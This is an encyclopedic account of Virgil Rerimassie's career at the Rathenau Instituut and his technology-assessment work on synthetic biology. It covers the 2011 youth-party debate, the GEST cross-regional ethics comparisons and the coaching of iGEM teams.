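# Virgil Rerimassie: career and work in technology assessment at the Rathenau Instituut

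## Education, posts and the institute he worked for

Virgil Rerimassie is a Dutch researcher with a background in law and in science and technology studies. In the 2010s he worked at the Rathenau Instituut in The Hague, which studies how new technologies affect society and reports its findings to parliament and the public. Most of his work there concerned synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and systems, or the redesign of existing ones, for useful purposes. Examples include bacteria that produce a cheap malaria drug and algae that make fuel. His profession is technology assessment (TA), the study of a technology's social, ethical and legal effects to inform political and public debate.

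Rerimassie's career is of interest largely because he helped to organise debates about synthetic biology when the technology had barely left the laboratory. *SynBio Politics* (2014), which he published with his colleague Dirk Stemerding, cites a 2010 European survey in which 83 percent of EU citizens had never heard of synthetic biology. He later analysed this early work in articles and a doctoral thesis, and is one of the main sources on it.

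### Technology assessment

The oldest branch of technology assessment tries to identify the risks of a new technology in time for governments to regulate them. In synthetic biology, these risks are accidents with modified organisms (biosafety) and deliberate misuse, for instance by terrorists (biosecurity).

TA has since expanded well beyond assessing risk. Rerimassie and Stemerding describe one branch that promotes public discussion of wider social and ethical questions through opinion surveys and occasional focus groups. In another, assessors work directly with scientists and engineers while the technology is still taking shape. Examples of such collaboration in synthetic biology were still scarce in 2014. They thought the most noteworthy came from iGEM, the international Genetically Engineered Machines competition, in which student teams build microorganisms with new properties and must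 also examine the social aspects of their projects.

They complain that these activities are hardly connected. Work on regulation reaches politicians, but public dialogues and laboratory collaborations are much less tied to political decisions.

Betten, Rerimassie and colleagues (2018) trace the theory behind the collaborative branch in *Constructing future scenarios as a tool to foster responsible research and innovation*. "Constructive" TA starts from the idea that science and society develop together. If so, measuring the impact of a finished technology comes too late, and it makes more sense to involve more people in the design. "Real-time" TA puts social research alongside natural science and engineering from the start. Both contributed to responsible research and innovation (RRI), an approach promoted by the European Commission that brings social needs and values into research from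 an early stage.

Technology assessors who start before a product exists can still influence its design, but they have little to show politicians. Rerimassie and Stemerding acknowledge in their report that the issues mostly concern uncertain future developments and do not easily lend themselves to parliamentary or public debate. This is awkward for the Rathenau Instituut, whose main task is to inform parliament.

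### The Rathenau Instituut

The institute is named after G.W. Rathenau (1911–1989), a professor of experimental physics in Amsterdam who also directed the physics laboratory of the electronics company Philips. He became nationally known as chairman of a commission, set up in 1978, on the social consequences of micro-electronics. The commission recommended systematic, continuing study of the social significance of all technological advances. This led to the Netherlands Organization for Technology Assessment, which started in 1986 and became the Rathenau Instituut on 2 June 1994.

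The Rathenau Instituut is a small organisation with a staff of just over fifty, including physicists, biologists, philosophers and lawyers, according to *The dutch Rathenau Instituut*, a profile from EPTA, the European network of technology assessment offices. The profile dates from the institute's work programme for 2021 and 2022. The institute draws up a new programme every two years after consulting a range of groups in society. It falls administratively under the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences.

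The fullest account of its position comes from Rerimassie himself. Rerimassie (2016), in *Exploring Political Views on Synthetic Biology in the Netherlands*, quotes the formal description of its TA task, which is "to contribute to societal debate and the formation of political opinion" on issues that arise from science and technology. The description names ethical, social, cultural and legal aspects, and it singles out both chambers of the Dutch parliament and the European Parliament as bodies the institute should help to form an opinion. (A separate task, science system assessment, concerns the way research itself is organised.)

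Rerimassie compares the institute with its British counterpart, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which is part of parliament and works closely with its members. The Rathenau Instituut counts the Dutch parliament and government as its main clients, but it works at a distance from both and sets its own strategy and work plan. The drawback, according to Rerimassie, is that this position "does not guarantee an audience" in parliament.

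The institute's early work on synthetic biology shows both the freedom and the drawback. Its researchers took up the subject because the number of scientists and publications was growing, and because they were already interested in NBIC convergence, the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. In 2006 one of them went to a synthetic biology conference in Berkeley, and the institute published its report *Constructing Life*. A Dutch version followed in 2007, with a short message to parliament. Members of the Labour Party then questioned the cabinet, which agreed that the field needed watching and asked the Commission on Genetic Modification, an advisory body, to do so. Synthetic biology did not become a topic of debate in parliament for the next five years.

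The missing audience is a real drawback of the institute's independence, but probably not the main reason for those five quiet years. Rerimassie writes that the institute's position clearly influenced its activities on synthetic biology, but he attributes the silence to the field still being largely confined to the laboratory, with few concrete applications. The institute had also learned from the political debate on nanotechnology, and expected members of parliament to put more urgent matters first. An office inside parliament would have faced the same members with the same full agenda, and the article does not compare the Dutch case with a country where such an office did better.

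Its independence also left the institute free to seek other audiences. In *Early engagement with synthetic biology in the Netherlands*, Rerimassie (2015) groups its efforts by audience (politics, science and technology, or society at large) and separates activities that only inform people from those that engage them in discussion. The institute ran a workshop with the Dutch Foundation for Christian Philosophy, contributed to an educational magazine on the life sciences and presented its work at synthetic biology conferences. In 2011 it turned to the political parties' youth organisations to reach a political audience, and their members debated with iGEM students at the Meeting of Young Minds.

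### Education and posts

Rerimassie has two master's degrees, an LLM in constitutional and administrative law and an MA in science and technology studies, the social study of how science and technology develop. His profile on the website of SYNENERGENE, an EU-funded project (2013–2017) on responsible research and innovation in synthetic biology, lists both degrees.

During his studies he did legal work for the Dutch Council for Refugees. He then worked at the Ministry of Housing, Spatial Planning and Environmental Affairs before he moved to the Rathenau Instituut. In its 2007 message to parliament, the institute had urged this same ministry to investigate the risks of synthetic biology, his later subject. The author note in *SynBio Politics* gives no details of his work at the ministry, so the overlap may be a coincidence.

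Rerimassie was at the institute by May 2012, when it published *Politiek over leven* (roughly, "Politics about life"), which he wrote with Stemerding. The 2014 English edition, *SynBio Politics*, describes him as a junior researcher working mainly on synthetic biology and nanotechnology. By then he was also taking part in two European projects: SYNENERGENE, for which he coached iGEM teams, and Global Ethics in Science and Technology (GEST, 2011–2014), which compared ethics debates in Europe, China and India. The SYNENERGENE profile calls him a researcher in the institute's Technology Assessment department.

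### Van Est and Stemerding

Dirk Stemerding, a senior researcher in technology assessment, was Rerimassie's most frequent co-author and one of two senior colleagues who appear throughout his publications. Stemerding led the work on synthetic biology in GEST and the activities on the field's possible futures in SYNENERGENE. He had earlier been responsible for the public policy part of a European project on synthetic biology and human health. He ranked above Rerimassie when they wrote together, including on the reports that list Rerimassie first.

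Rinie van Est, a physicist and political scientist, has worked at the institute since 1997 and is one of its research coordinators. His 1999 doctoral thesis was about the politics of wind energy in California and Denmark. Around 2014 the Dutch engineering society KIVI introduced him to a lecture audience as the institute's "trend catcher". His 2014 essay *Intimate Technology* takes its title from his term for technology that is in us, between us, knows about us or behaves like us. The essay credits Rerimassie and two others with assistance.

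Van Est has also worked one day a week at Eindhoven University of Technology since 2000 and has held its chair of Technology Assessment and Governance since 2019, according to the university's staff profile, *Rinie van Est*. The Rathenau Instituut, not the university, pays him for the chair.

### What he wrote and what he helped with

Much of this work is joint, and Rerimassie's share in it varies a good deal. The table lists his main publications on synthetic biology, along with van Est's essay. It includes *Discourses on Synthetic Biology in Europe* (Stemerding and Rerimassie, 2013), a working paper written for GEST, and Rerimassie's doctoral thesis, *Shaping the unknown* (2023).

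| Date | Publication | Kind | Rerimassie's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | Rerimassie and Stemerding, *Politiek over leven* | Institute report | Co-author, named first |
| July 2013 | Stemerding and Rerimassie, *Discourses on Synthetic Biology in Europe* | Working paper | Co-author, named second |
| 2014 | Rerimassie and Stemerding, *SynBio Politics* | Institute report | Co-author, named first |
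| 2014 | Van Est, *Intimate Technology* | Institute essay | Assistant |
| August 2015 | Rerimassie, *Early engagement with synthetic biology in the Netherlands* | Book chapter | Sole author |
| April 2016 | Rerimassie, *Exploring Political Views on Synthetic Biology in the Netherlands* | Journal article | Sole author |
| September 2018 | Betten and colleagues, *Constructing future scenarios* | Journal article | Co-author, second of five |
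| September 2023 | Rerimassie, *Shaping the unknown* | Doctoral thesis | Sole author |

He also co-wrote *Future making and responsible governance of innovation in synthetic biology*, a journal article on the SYNENERGENE work, as third author with Stemerding, Betten and two others.

*SynBio Politics* is an updated English edition of *Politiek over leven*, with newer figures and without the Dutch book's appendix of pamphlets by the youth organisations, so it makes sense to count the two as one work.

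Both editions of Rerimassie and Stemerding's report contain two techno-moral vignettes that they did not write. These are short fictional scenes of a future in which a technology is in use and raises a moral question. They come from a larger set that the institute commissioned from two philosophers, Tsjalling Swierstra and Marianne Boenink, and their master's students. The report's web page assigns final authorship of the vignettes to Swierstra and Boenink, and lists Rerimassie among the people who commented on drafts.

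The publications also went through different kinds of review. A two-person editorial committee reviewed the quality of the working paper's series, and Stemerding, the paper's first author, was one of its members. That is a lighter check than review by a journal's outside referees. The 2016 article, which Rerimassie wrote alone, and the thesis are the best starting points for his own most thoroughly tested views.

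### Eindhoven and the doctorate

The 2016 article gives the Rathenau Instituut as his only affiliation. The 2018 article by Betten and colleagues lists the Rathenau Instituut, the VU University in Amsterdam and Eindhoven University of Technology. Eindhoven awarded him his doctorate on 15 September 2023.

His thesis examines what role technology assessment (TA) can play in aligning synthetic biology with society. According to *Crossing Paths*, an account by the Bassetti Foundation, an Italian foundation for responsible innovation, he draws on his experience as a practitioner at the Rathenau Instituut and looks at TA at the level of institutions, organisations and single projects. The foundation's writer, who had known him since they both presented posters at a conference in 2014, does not name his employer at the time of the defence. The latest affiliations in any of these publications are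 from 2018.

The thesis gives an insider's view of the institute. Its supervisors were Geert Verbong and van Est, the institute's research coordinator, whose Eindhoven chair the institute pays for. The examining committee included Wiebe Bijker, who had sat on the institute's board when it published *Politiek over leven* and *SynBio Politics*. Some of the people who judged Rerimassie's account of the institute's work had therefore shared responsibility for it. That doesn't make the analysis wrong, and an outsider could hardly have known in such detail how the projects came about. The 2015 chapter and the 2016 article call for similar caution, since he wrote at least the article while the institute employed him. They are good evidence of what the institute did and why, but weaker evidence that its work was effective.

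## Should political parties debate synthetic biology before it reaches the market?

Rerimassie and Stemerding wrote *SynBio Politics* to persuade political parties and NGOs to form views on synthetic biology while it was still mostly laboratory research. Rerimassie cites a count of 39 English-language reports that experts had written on the field's ethical, legal and social aspects between 2004 and 2011. The reports covered much the same questions: how to guard against accidents and misuse, who should own the results, whether there are moral limits to making life, and how to involve the public. Another report would probably not have settled these questions, because the answers depend on what people value and whom they trust, and in a democracy it is up to parties and voters to work those out.

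Parties also can't simply take the answers from their existing programmes. Greens are used to thinking that what is natural is also sustainable. In 2014 the Belgian firm Ecover announced a soap made with oil from modified algae, to replace palm kernel oil, whose production is a major cause of tropical deforestation. A group of NGOs petitioned against the soap as unnatural. A Green party would have had to choose between naturalness and sustainability. Christian parties have to decide whether engineering life amounts to playing God. Such questions take time to answer, and the research is already receiving public money. If a party waits for a product, researchers and investors may make the important choices without it.

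The Dutch government took a different view. In December 2009 the minister of economic affairs, Maria van der Hoeven, told parliament that an official public dialogue only made sense if it could focus on well-defined applications in the fairly near future. This is a serious objection, since people who debate a technology without products are largely debating guesses. The Rathenau Instituut got around it by giving the debaters concrete material to discuss, in the form of existing student projects and stories about hypothetical products.

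### The Meeting of Young Minds

The projects came from the iGEM competition, in which teams have a few months to design a microorganism out of BioBricks, standard pieces of DNA that fit together. Teams take BioBricks from an open database and add new ones to it. The competition grew out of a 2003 summer course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Five teams took part in 2004, and 160 teams from 30 countries took part in 2011. That year a team from Imperial College London engineered gut bacteria to enter plant roots and produce a growth hormone there. Plants grown from seeds coated with the bacteria might hold soil in place in regions at risk of turning into desert. The team designed a safeguard to keep the new genes from spreading to soil bacteria and consulted ecologists and NGOs, but the project never got beyond a proof of concept.

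In 2011 iGEM held its European and African round in Amsterdam, and the institute planned a debate for the evening before. It expected members of parliament to be too busy, so it invited the parties' youth organisations. Their members are roughly 14 to 27 years old, and most of these organisations can disagree with their parent party. They also produce future leaders. Mark Rutte, prime minister at the time, had been active in one.

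Nine of the ten parties in parliament had a youth organisation, and seven of the nine agreed to take part.

| Youth organisation | Mother party | Party's outlook | Position on synthetic biology in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young Democrats | D66 | Social liberal | Most enthusiastic |
| Young Socialists | PvdA | Social democratic | Enthusiastic, but judge case by case |
| DWARS | GroenLinks | Green, left-wing | Fairly open, wary of release into nature |
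| CDJA | CDA | Christian democratic | Prohibit, with exceptions |
| SGP-jongeren | SGP | Conservative Protestant | Critical, wants strict political control |
| PerspectieF | ChristenUnie | Social Christian | Same, in a joint pamphlet with SGP-jongeren |
| PINK! | Partij voor de Dieren | Animal welfare, Green | Critical, doubts the need for it |

The groups knew almost nothing about synthetic biology. Each set up a working group of about five people, and the institute invited these working groups to a kick-off event with its researchers and former iGEM participants. It then gave them selected reports and took them to Delft, where they visited laboratories and heard from student teams and from experts on risk, intellectual property and philosophy.

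It also supplied the techno-moral vignettes, two of which Rerimassie and Stemerding reprint. In one, a scientist watches protesters from a window. His work has ended the world's dependence on fossil fuel, but companies have bought up supposed wasteland in Africa and South America to grow the biomass, and the people who lived there have lost their homes. He shouts that he is not responsible for what others do with his inventions. In the other, a girl gets a kit for making glow-in-the-dark fish, grows bored with them and throws them out with the chemical waste.

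Each group then wrote a two-page pamphlet with its general view and some position statements. The institute set no further requirements. It used the pamphlets to pick three themes on which the groups seemed to disagree: promises, regulation and ownership.

The debate took place on 30 September 2011 in the main auditorium of the VU University in Amsterdam, before 350 to 400 people. A researcher from the institute moderated. Each theme was allotted half an hour. Two opposing youth organisations opened each round at centre stage. The other organisations and six iGEM students, from two London teams and from Potsdam, Paris, Freiburg and Leuven, could then step up to interruption microphones like those in the Dutch parliament. The institute gave the young politicians somewhat more time because the students had joined late and it mainly wanted to hear partisan views.

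### What divided them

In his 2016 article, Rerimassie revisited the debate and the pamphlets and sorted them under four headings he adapted from the GEST project: innovation, risk, ethics, and power and control.

All seven groups saw possible benefits, mainly for the climate and medicine, but they disagreed about whether synthetic biology was needed to achieve them. The Young Democrats thought the world could not risk excluding any innovation. PINK! replied that hunger in poor countries is a problem of distribution, which new organisms will not fix. Even the scientists disagreed about patents. In a quick poll, most people in the hall supported open source, but a student from University College London objected that biology, unlike programming, needs facilities costing millions, and that researchers need patents to protect their interests.

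The clearest result on risk was that most of the youth organisations were very worried about releasing modified organisms into the environment. Even DWARS, which otherwise rather liked the field, shared this worry. The Imperial College student answered that deserts were spreading every day and that synthetic biology might help to undo the damage. The Young Democrats agreed and wanted to compare the risks of acting with those of not acting, instead of treating the status quo as safe.

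The deepest disagreement was about ethics. The Young Democrats saw a cell as a machine made of molecules and gave life as such no special moral status, so they thought anyone who one day creates life in a laboratory should be able to patent it. They made an exception for animals and people, who can feel. The CDJA held that nature has intrinsic value and must not be treated merely as a machine. SGP-jongeren and PerspectieF honoured God as the creator of all life but did not yet take a position. They wrote that the Bible gave no clear yes or no and that Christians had not yet thought the matter through, which is a good reason to start the debate early.

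On power and control, the CDJA wanted to ban everything and then grant exceptions, for example for drugs against very serious diseases. The Young Democrats trusted scientists and saw openness as the best defence against misuse. The student from Freiburg thought the existing rules were already too strict and proposed an oath for synthetic biologists, modelled on the one doctors take. The Young Socialists, DWARS and the CDJA all favoured judging applications one by one, and DWARS and the CDJA called for committees to do it.

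DWARS is the clearest example of how a youth organisation reached its position. Its parent party, GroenLinks, had long opposed genetic modification, mainly in food, as a threat to biodiversity, ecological balance and farmers in the global south. After a discussion evening for its members, DWARS adopted a formal vision statement. The group admitted that genetic modification faced the same resistance in GroenLinks as nuclear energy, but proposed to examine where genetic modification had fallen short and where synthetic biology might serve the common good. It argued that rejecting the field in advance would not suit a progressive party, especially as the technology might save lives. It also argued, partly out of fatalism, that nobody could stop these developments and that the only question was how to use them.

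In the debate, DWARS was willing to discuss medical uses but extremely reluctant to release organisms into nature. Its spokesperson, Eline van Nistelrooij, worried about bioterrorism and asked whether it would be fair to patent an AIDS therapy in the United States and sell it at a high price in Africa. DWARS also wanted politicians to regulate the field, since scientists who regulated themselves would have a conflict of interest.

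Rerimassie calls this openness the most remarkable departure from party tradition in the debate. The departure is real but smaller than it looks. GroenLinks had objected mainly to food crops, which farmers grow in the open. DWARS dropped the rejection of the technique itself but kept the worry about release and the concern for poor countries. Rerimassie also warns that the comparison is difficult, because the parties had argued about modified crops for a decade but had never debated synthetic biology.

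The CDJA, the CDA's youth organisation, moved the other way. The CDA had supported biotechnology in crops but resisted it in animals, and the CDJA applied the stricter standard to the entire field. The Young Socialists were also somewhat more liberal than their mother party. The other four youth organisations stayed close to the party line. A party's record on older biotechnology is therefore a decent guide to its likely view of synthetic biology, but it was wrong in enough cases to make the exercise worthwhile.

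### How far to trust the result

The institute chose what these beginners read and whom they heard, and could easily have steered them. Rerimassie acknowledges this danger, but replies that the reading list ranged from Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering to the ETC Group, a fierce critic of the field, and that the groups wrote their pamphlets by their own procedures. His reply is fair with regard to the reading. The two reprinted vignettes are less balanced because both show something that has gone wrong, though they were meant to raise moral questions. Still, the Young Democrats and PINK! had the same preparation and came to nearly opposite conclusions.

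The missing groups are a bigger problem. The institute failed to recruit the youth organisations of the centre-right VVD (the JOVD) and the Socialist Party (ROOD), and Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom had none to invite. Rerimassie concedes that this left out three important parties, including the VVD, which had won the two elections before he wrote.

Their absence probably led to more worry in the debate than there is in Dutch politics as a whole. In a survey of over a thousand Dutch people that Rerimassie and Stemerding use, those keenest on technology and least keen on regulation relatively often preferred D66 or the VVD. Of those two parties, only D66 had its youth organisation at the debate. Three of the seven groups were Christian, two of them from small parties. Most of the youth organisations feared the release of organisms, but that is weak evidence of how parliament would vote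 on it.

Most of the audience were iGEM students, and the institute had picked the six teams on stage because they excelled at public outreach. Rerimassie notes that the vote for open source was predictable because iGEM relies on it. Some speakers also adapted their arguments to the audience. The CDJA's representative first described nature as God's creation, then offered a Darwinian version of the same argument for the scientists in the hall. Rerimassie points out that the audience applauded every contribution, including the highly critical ones, though this is evidence of politeness more than of changed opinions.

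He was also assessing his own employer's event, which he describes as seemingly successful in broadening the debate and helping the participants to learn from each other. He offers little evidence beyond the applause, a student's friendly closing words and his own impression of the groups, and he reports no comparison of the participants' views before and after the event. The better evidence in his article is that the CDJA turned its pamphlet into an official resolution and DWARS took its statement to its members. The institute had asked for neither, so at least two of the seven organisations took the subject seriously enough to commit themselves.

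Rerimassie and Stemerding's own analysis raises another doubt. They found that the issues were in many respects not specific to synthetic biology, and that the positions largely followed general attitudes to technology. If so, an early debate may mostly reveal what people already thought about science. Their counterexample is the CDJA, which was more worried than its party's usual attitude would suggest, a difference they attribute to the technology touching life itself. This is only one case, but a party would want to discover such a difference before a vote.

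### From youth organisations to parliament

*SynBio Politics* ends with an agenda of three themes, one from each kind of technology assessment: risk regulation, public discussion, and work alongside scientists.

On risk, Rerimassie and Stemerding ask whether the rules for genetically modified organisms will still be adequate for synthetic ones, and how much weight precaution deserves. They also point out that preventing accidents depends on trust and openness, while preventing misuse depends on secrecy and organised distrust, so progress on the first doesn't automatically help with the second. In the Netherlands, the Commission on Genetic Modification was responsible for signalling new accident risks, but no body had that role for misuse.

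The topics they single out for public discussion are patents, the land that biofuel crops would take up in poor countries, and the conflict between sustainability and naturalness. They want to work with scientists on the choice of research priorities, with researchers, parties and NGOs examining future scenarios together.

In 2007 the institute had addressed its recommendations to the government. Now Rerimassie and Stemerding wanted the parties' research bureaus and think tanks, along with NGOs, to take the lead, because these could connect regulators, academics and campaigners who were holding separate debates. But the parties have little motive to do this, since their bureaus have few staff and a subject that most voters have never heard of wins no votes.

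In *Moderne biotechnologie in Nederland*, written for a parliamentary committee meeting on 9 November 2016, Rerimassie, van Est and colleagues (2016) urged politicians to develop a vision of where biotechnology should go. They saw a parallel with genetic modification, which a small circle began discussing in the 1970s as a safety issue and which led to a broad ethical debate once it was applied to plants, animals and people. Cheap DNA and the gene-editing technique CRISPR had now brought another such moment. Much of the discussion in 2016 was about whether gene-edited crops fell under the European rules on genetic modification. Rerimassie and his colleagues thought this important but did not want it to crowd out the question of what Dutch society wanted from biotechnology.

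They asked for an assessment of benefits and alternatives as well as risks, systematic monitoring for possible misuse, and room for citizens and interest groups to take part. They cited genetically modified food as a warning, because early silence about it had given way to entrenched conflict. Their model was Britain, where public dialogues had influenced how the government funded synthetic biology.

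The Meeting of Young Minds only reached members of parliament five years later, through this note. Rerimassie and colleagues cite *Politiek over leven*, the 2016 article and a report on a later meeting as evidence that many people consider it illegitimate to take risks with synthetic organisms in the environment. They call these events stakeholder dialogues. That term is too broad for an evening with six young politicians and six students, given who was missing.

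### Whether the wider debate came

Synthetic biology had begun to reach the market by then. The same note lists two citrus flavourings, an antibiotic and a soap as on sale or nearly on sale. Yet *Welcome to the baby shower* (Delsing, Rietveld and colleagues, 2025) still describes the Dutch conversation about the field as small-scale.

At Dutch Design Week in 2021, the institute bypassed the parties and invited visitors to a baby shower for a synthetic cell, with an empty crib and test tubes of the sugared anise seeds that the Dutch eat when a child is born. Researchers held about a thousand conversations in nine days and analysed roughly a hundred. The visitors were neither for nor against the technology. They hoped for medical and climate solutions, worried about who would control it, and wanted the government to organise dialogues and set limits. None mentioned economic growth as a goal,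 although it has long dominated Dutch innovation policy. Visitors to a design fair are not a cross-section of the country, but after a short explanation they could discuss a product that did not exist, which counts against the minister's view of 2009.

The government meanwhile drew up a long-term vision for biotechnology. The Rathenau Instituut's *Naar een visie op biotechnologie* (2024) gave the familiar advice to set social goals as well as promote the industry, consider values such as naturalness and justice, and involve citizens. The cabinet published its vision in 2025, aiming to put the Netherlands among the world's leaders by 2040. The consultancy Schuttelaar & Partners has since gathered citizens' hopes and concerns for the ministries working out the details.

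The latest and bleakest account is *Richting responsief biotechbeleid* (Delsing, van Dijk and Edelenbosch, 2026), a study for the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management of how well biotechnology policy responds to society. It drew on six interviews and a workshop with eighteen participants, several of whom said there was currently no public debate on biotechnology. Only a few civil society organisations were active. Others had more pressing causes or lacked money and expertise, and some refused to attend any more government meetings because their input never seemed to affect decisions. Officials found such input hard to weigh because it was often a matter of principle or emotion and fell outside their ministry's remit. These are mostly insiders' impressions. According to the Rathenau Instituut's *Verslag gezamenlijke responsiviteit voor bioveiligheid* (2026), most workshop participants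 were researchers or came from ministries and public agencies, though the Council of Churches also attended.

The broad debate that Rerimassie and Stemerding called for had still not happened fifteen years after the Meeting of Young Minds. This doesn't prove the minister right, because products came and the debate still did not follow. That organisations stopped attending suggests instead that people lose interest in a discussion when no decision depends on it. Nobody had to act on the youth organisations' positions either. Parties should probably form their views early, but they need to tie them to a decision, and the CDJA named one in 2011. Taxpayers fund much of the research, so politicians already make choices about synthetic biology each time they approve the budget.

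## Comparing ethics debates across continents and coaching student engineers

Values can also reach research policy through routes other than political parties, and Rerimassie worked on two of them. One was comparing ethics debates across continents for GEST. The other was coaching students in SYNENERGENE to think about social needs and values while they were still designing their organisms.

### How GEST defined an ethics debate

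The University of Central Lancashire in England led GEST from February 2011 to April 2014, with partners that included institutes in The Hague, Karlsruhe, Beijing and New Delhi. They studied new food technologies (mainly genetically modified crops), nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Ladikas, Chaturvedi and colleagues published the results in the open-access book *Science and Technology Governance and Ethics* (2015). Rerimassie co-wrote four of its twelve chapters.

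The editors define an ethics debate as "a common platform for deliberation and discussion of values in society". Such a debate draws on people's perceptions of right and wrong, reflects their culture and aims to inform policy, so lay opinions belong in it as much as professional ethicists' arguments. The editors point out that policymakers can't easily go against public sentiment, and that a debate about ethics is always partly about policy because it concerns what to allow and what to forbid.

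This broad definition let the project use opinion surveys and national constitutions as evidence. But surveys show what people think is right, not whether they have good reasons for thinking so, and constitutions show what governments profess. The difference matters most in China, where, according to the book, the government defines the collective interest in science policy without public debate.

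### Public views of science

Rerimassie was first author of the chapter on public perceptions. He and his co-authors compared the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion poll, with a Chinese national survey of scientific literacy and the India Science Report of 2005. The European figures below are from 2010, except for the 2014 figure on faith.

| Share of respondents who | Europe | China | India |
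|---|---|---|---|
| Are interested in science and technology (China: in new scientific discoveries) | 79% | 72% | 30% |
| Think science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable | 66% | 89% | 77% |
| Think scientists' knowledge makes them dangerous (China: "scary") | 53% | 14% | No figure |
| Think we rely too much on science and not enough on faith | 39% | 16% | No figure |
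| Think the benefits of science outweigh the harm | 46% | 74% | No figure |

The Chinese were the most optimistic and the Europeans the most torn. Forty-nine percent of Europeans would stop a technology with poorly understood risks even if they expected benefits from it, yet 52 percent thought that too much attention to such risks would slow progress. Indians were mostly positive, although 39 percent expected technology to eventually destroy the Earth.

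According to the paper, the surveys differ in date and wording, and India had only one suitable survey, with a limited sample. Wording alone can make a large difference. The Eurobarometer found 45 percent interested in science in 2001 and 76 percent in 2005, when the question was worded differently. That 31-point gap is larger than the 23-point gap between Europe and China on whether science improves life. The 39-point gap on whether scientists are dangerous is harder to attribute to such differences, though "dangerous" and "scary" don't mean quite the same thing.

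The chapter concludes that a positive image of science does not appear to depend on education or income. Its own figures for India don't fit that conclusion, since 56 percent of illiterate respondents thought science improved life, compared with 98 percent of postgraduates. GEST later made directly comparable surveys one of the five recommendations in its final report.

### European values and embryo testing

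Rerimassie wrote the chapter on European values with the ethicist Doris Schroeder. They start from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers dignity, freedoms, equality, solidarity, citizens' rights and justice, and add sustainability from the Treaty of Lisbon. The charter binds EU institutions, but member states only when they carry out EU law. Schroeder and Rerimassie see in it a culture that puts individual rights ahead of the common good. For example, researchers may not experiment on people against their will, however useful the results would be.

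Their test case is preimplantation genetic diagnosis, in which doctors test embryos created by in vitro fertilisation and transfer to the womb only those without a particular genetic condition. Britain (then an EU member), the Netherlands and Germany all allowed it for acute life-threatening conditions and prohibited it for choosing a child's sex without a medical reason. They disagreed about the cases in between. Britain and the Netherlands let parents screen out genes that raise the risk of breast cancer, but Germany did not. Only Britain let parents select an embryo whose tissue would match that of a sick older sibling. The Dutch rules forbade this because the parents would be conceiving one child only to benefit another.

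National rules also had limited reach. Schroeder and Rerimassie cite a 2011 German study that found a single Belgian centre tested embryos for around a hundred German couples a year.

The wider project, GEST, contrasted Europe's values with those of China (progress, affluence, peace and harmony) and India (development, self-reliance and "scientific temper", meaning a scientific outlook). But three neighbours with a common charter can't agree on embryo testing, so these lists of values are a poor guide to what any one government will decide.

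### Synthetic biology in three regions

Stemerding, Rerimassie, van Est and four colleagues drew up a framework for comparing the debates, and Rerimassie later adapted it for the Dutch youth organisations. In the original version, reflective ethics (the work of ethicists and technology assessors) and lay morality (the views of the wider public) are separate themes that cut across innovation, risk, and power and control.

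They concluded that risk dominated the European debate in all three technology fields, while innovation dominated in China and India. Yet GEST states in its final report that innovation dominated the nanotechnology debate in every region, including Europe. The framework is useful for sorting arguments, but the project evidently had no agreed way to measure which kind dominated.

Rerimassie was also first author of the chapter on synthetic biology. Its European part draws on the working paper by Stemerding and Rerimassie. European public funders allocated about €450 million to synthetic biology between 2004 and 2014. NGOs such as Friends of the Earth demanded strict precaution, and the EU paid for several studies of the ethical and legal questions. Policymakers and scientists remembered how badly the public had received earlier technologies, so they wanted to involve people early.

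The Chinese government began funding synthetic biology around 2008 and later made it one of twelve priority technologies in its five-year plan for biotechnology. Chinese scientists discussed safety, but they and the government saw missing out as a much bigger risk. One scientist, Du Lin, thought the purpose of discussing ethics was to prepare answers to future opposition from abroad, and that the discussion should not hold up research.

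India had only a few research groups. A government task force wanted to direct the field toward national needs and to address ethical and social questions from the start. It cited the bad results of a premature push for biofuels, though it also named biofuels as a key application.

The evidence for the two Asian countries is thin. The account of India rests mainly on that one task force. The paper states that the Chinese public trusts the government to manage synthetic biology, but it also notes that only the EU had surveyed public awareness of the field, so it is unclear whether enough people in China had heard of synthetic biology to have a view on who should manage it.

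In the chapter, Rerimassie and his co-authors found that Chinese and Indian discussions of ethics often repeated European arguments instead of starting from local concerns. They wanted stronger ethical debate within each region and a global forum for exchange, for which they suggested UNESCO and the iGEM competition. The GEST team likewise did not want China and India to copy European institutions, and thought Europe could learn from the two countries' focus on social goals such as access and equity.

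### Coaching iGEM teams

SYNENERGENE had 27 partners in 16 countries and received €3.96 million from the EU, according to its *Fact Sheet*. Its subject, responsible research and innovation (RRI), has many definitions. Betten and colleagues quote a demanding one that the European Commission published in 2013. Under it, everyone involved in research should learn early about its consequences and the alternatives, judge both by social needs and moral values, and use the results as "functional requirements" for the design, so that values affect the product.

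The Rathenau Instituut led the project's work on real-time technology assessment, which involved iGEM teams. Selected teams received 5,000 euros and help from a project partner, according to the *Final Report Summary* from CORDIS, the EU's research results service. Each team wrote two kinds of scenario.

An application scenario is a realistic account of how people might produce and use the team's invention. To write one, students map the people the invention would affect, invent a typical user, trace the product's life cycle and sketch a business model. In the SYNENERGENE interview *iGEM as RRI laboratory* (2015), Stemerding and Rerimassie give the example of a 2010 team from Bristol that designed bacteria to detect nitrates in soil, so that farmers can use fertiliser more precisely. The students chose smaller-scale farmers as their market, worked out what the product would need to offer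 them and at what cost, and compared it with satellite imaging.

Each team also wrote a techno-moral vignette, like those the institute had given the Dutch youth organisations. Students learned from the guidelines to look beyond "hard" impacts, such as health risks, to "soft" ones, such as conflicts of values. For example, the Wageningen UR iGEM team (2014), which was developing bacteria to protect banana plants from a fungus, raised questions about public choice by imagining a future in which its product was widely used. Writing both kinds of scenario makes sense because a practical product can still be unwelcome.

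Rerimassie and Afke Wieke Betten of VU University coached the teams in the first round. They met the students on Skype, answered emails and commented on drafts, focusing on whatever the students had neglected or found difficult, such as soft impacts. The students remained responsible for the work.

### What the seven teams learned

The two coaches then studied the experience and contributed equally to the resulting article by Betten and colleagues. It covers seven teams of 10 to 21 students from May to October 2014. Rerimassie coached the teams from Groningen, Munich, Eindhoven and Tufts University in the United States, and Betten those from Bielefeld, Darmstadt and Wageningen. A few weeks after the iGEM final, the researchers held exit interviews with 12 team members, seven of them from Rerimassie's teams. They also used their own notes, recordings of two workshops and the teams' writings.

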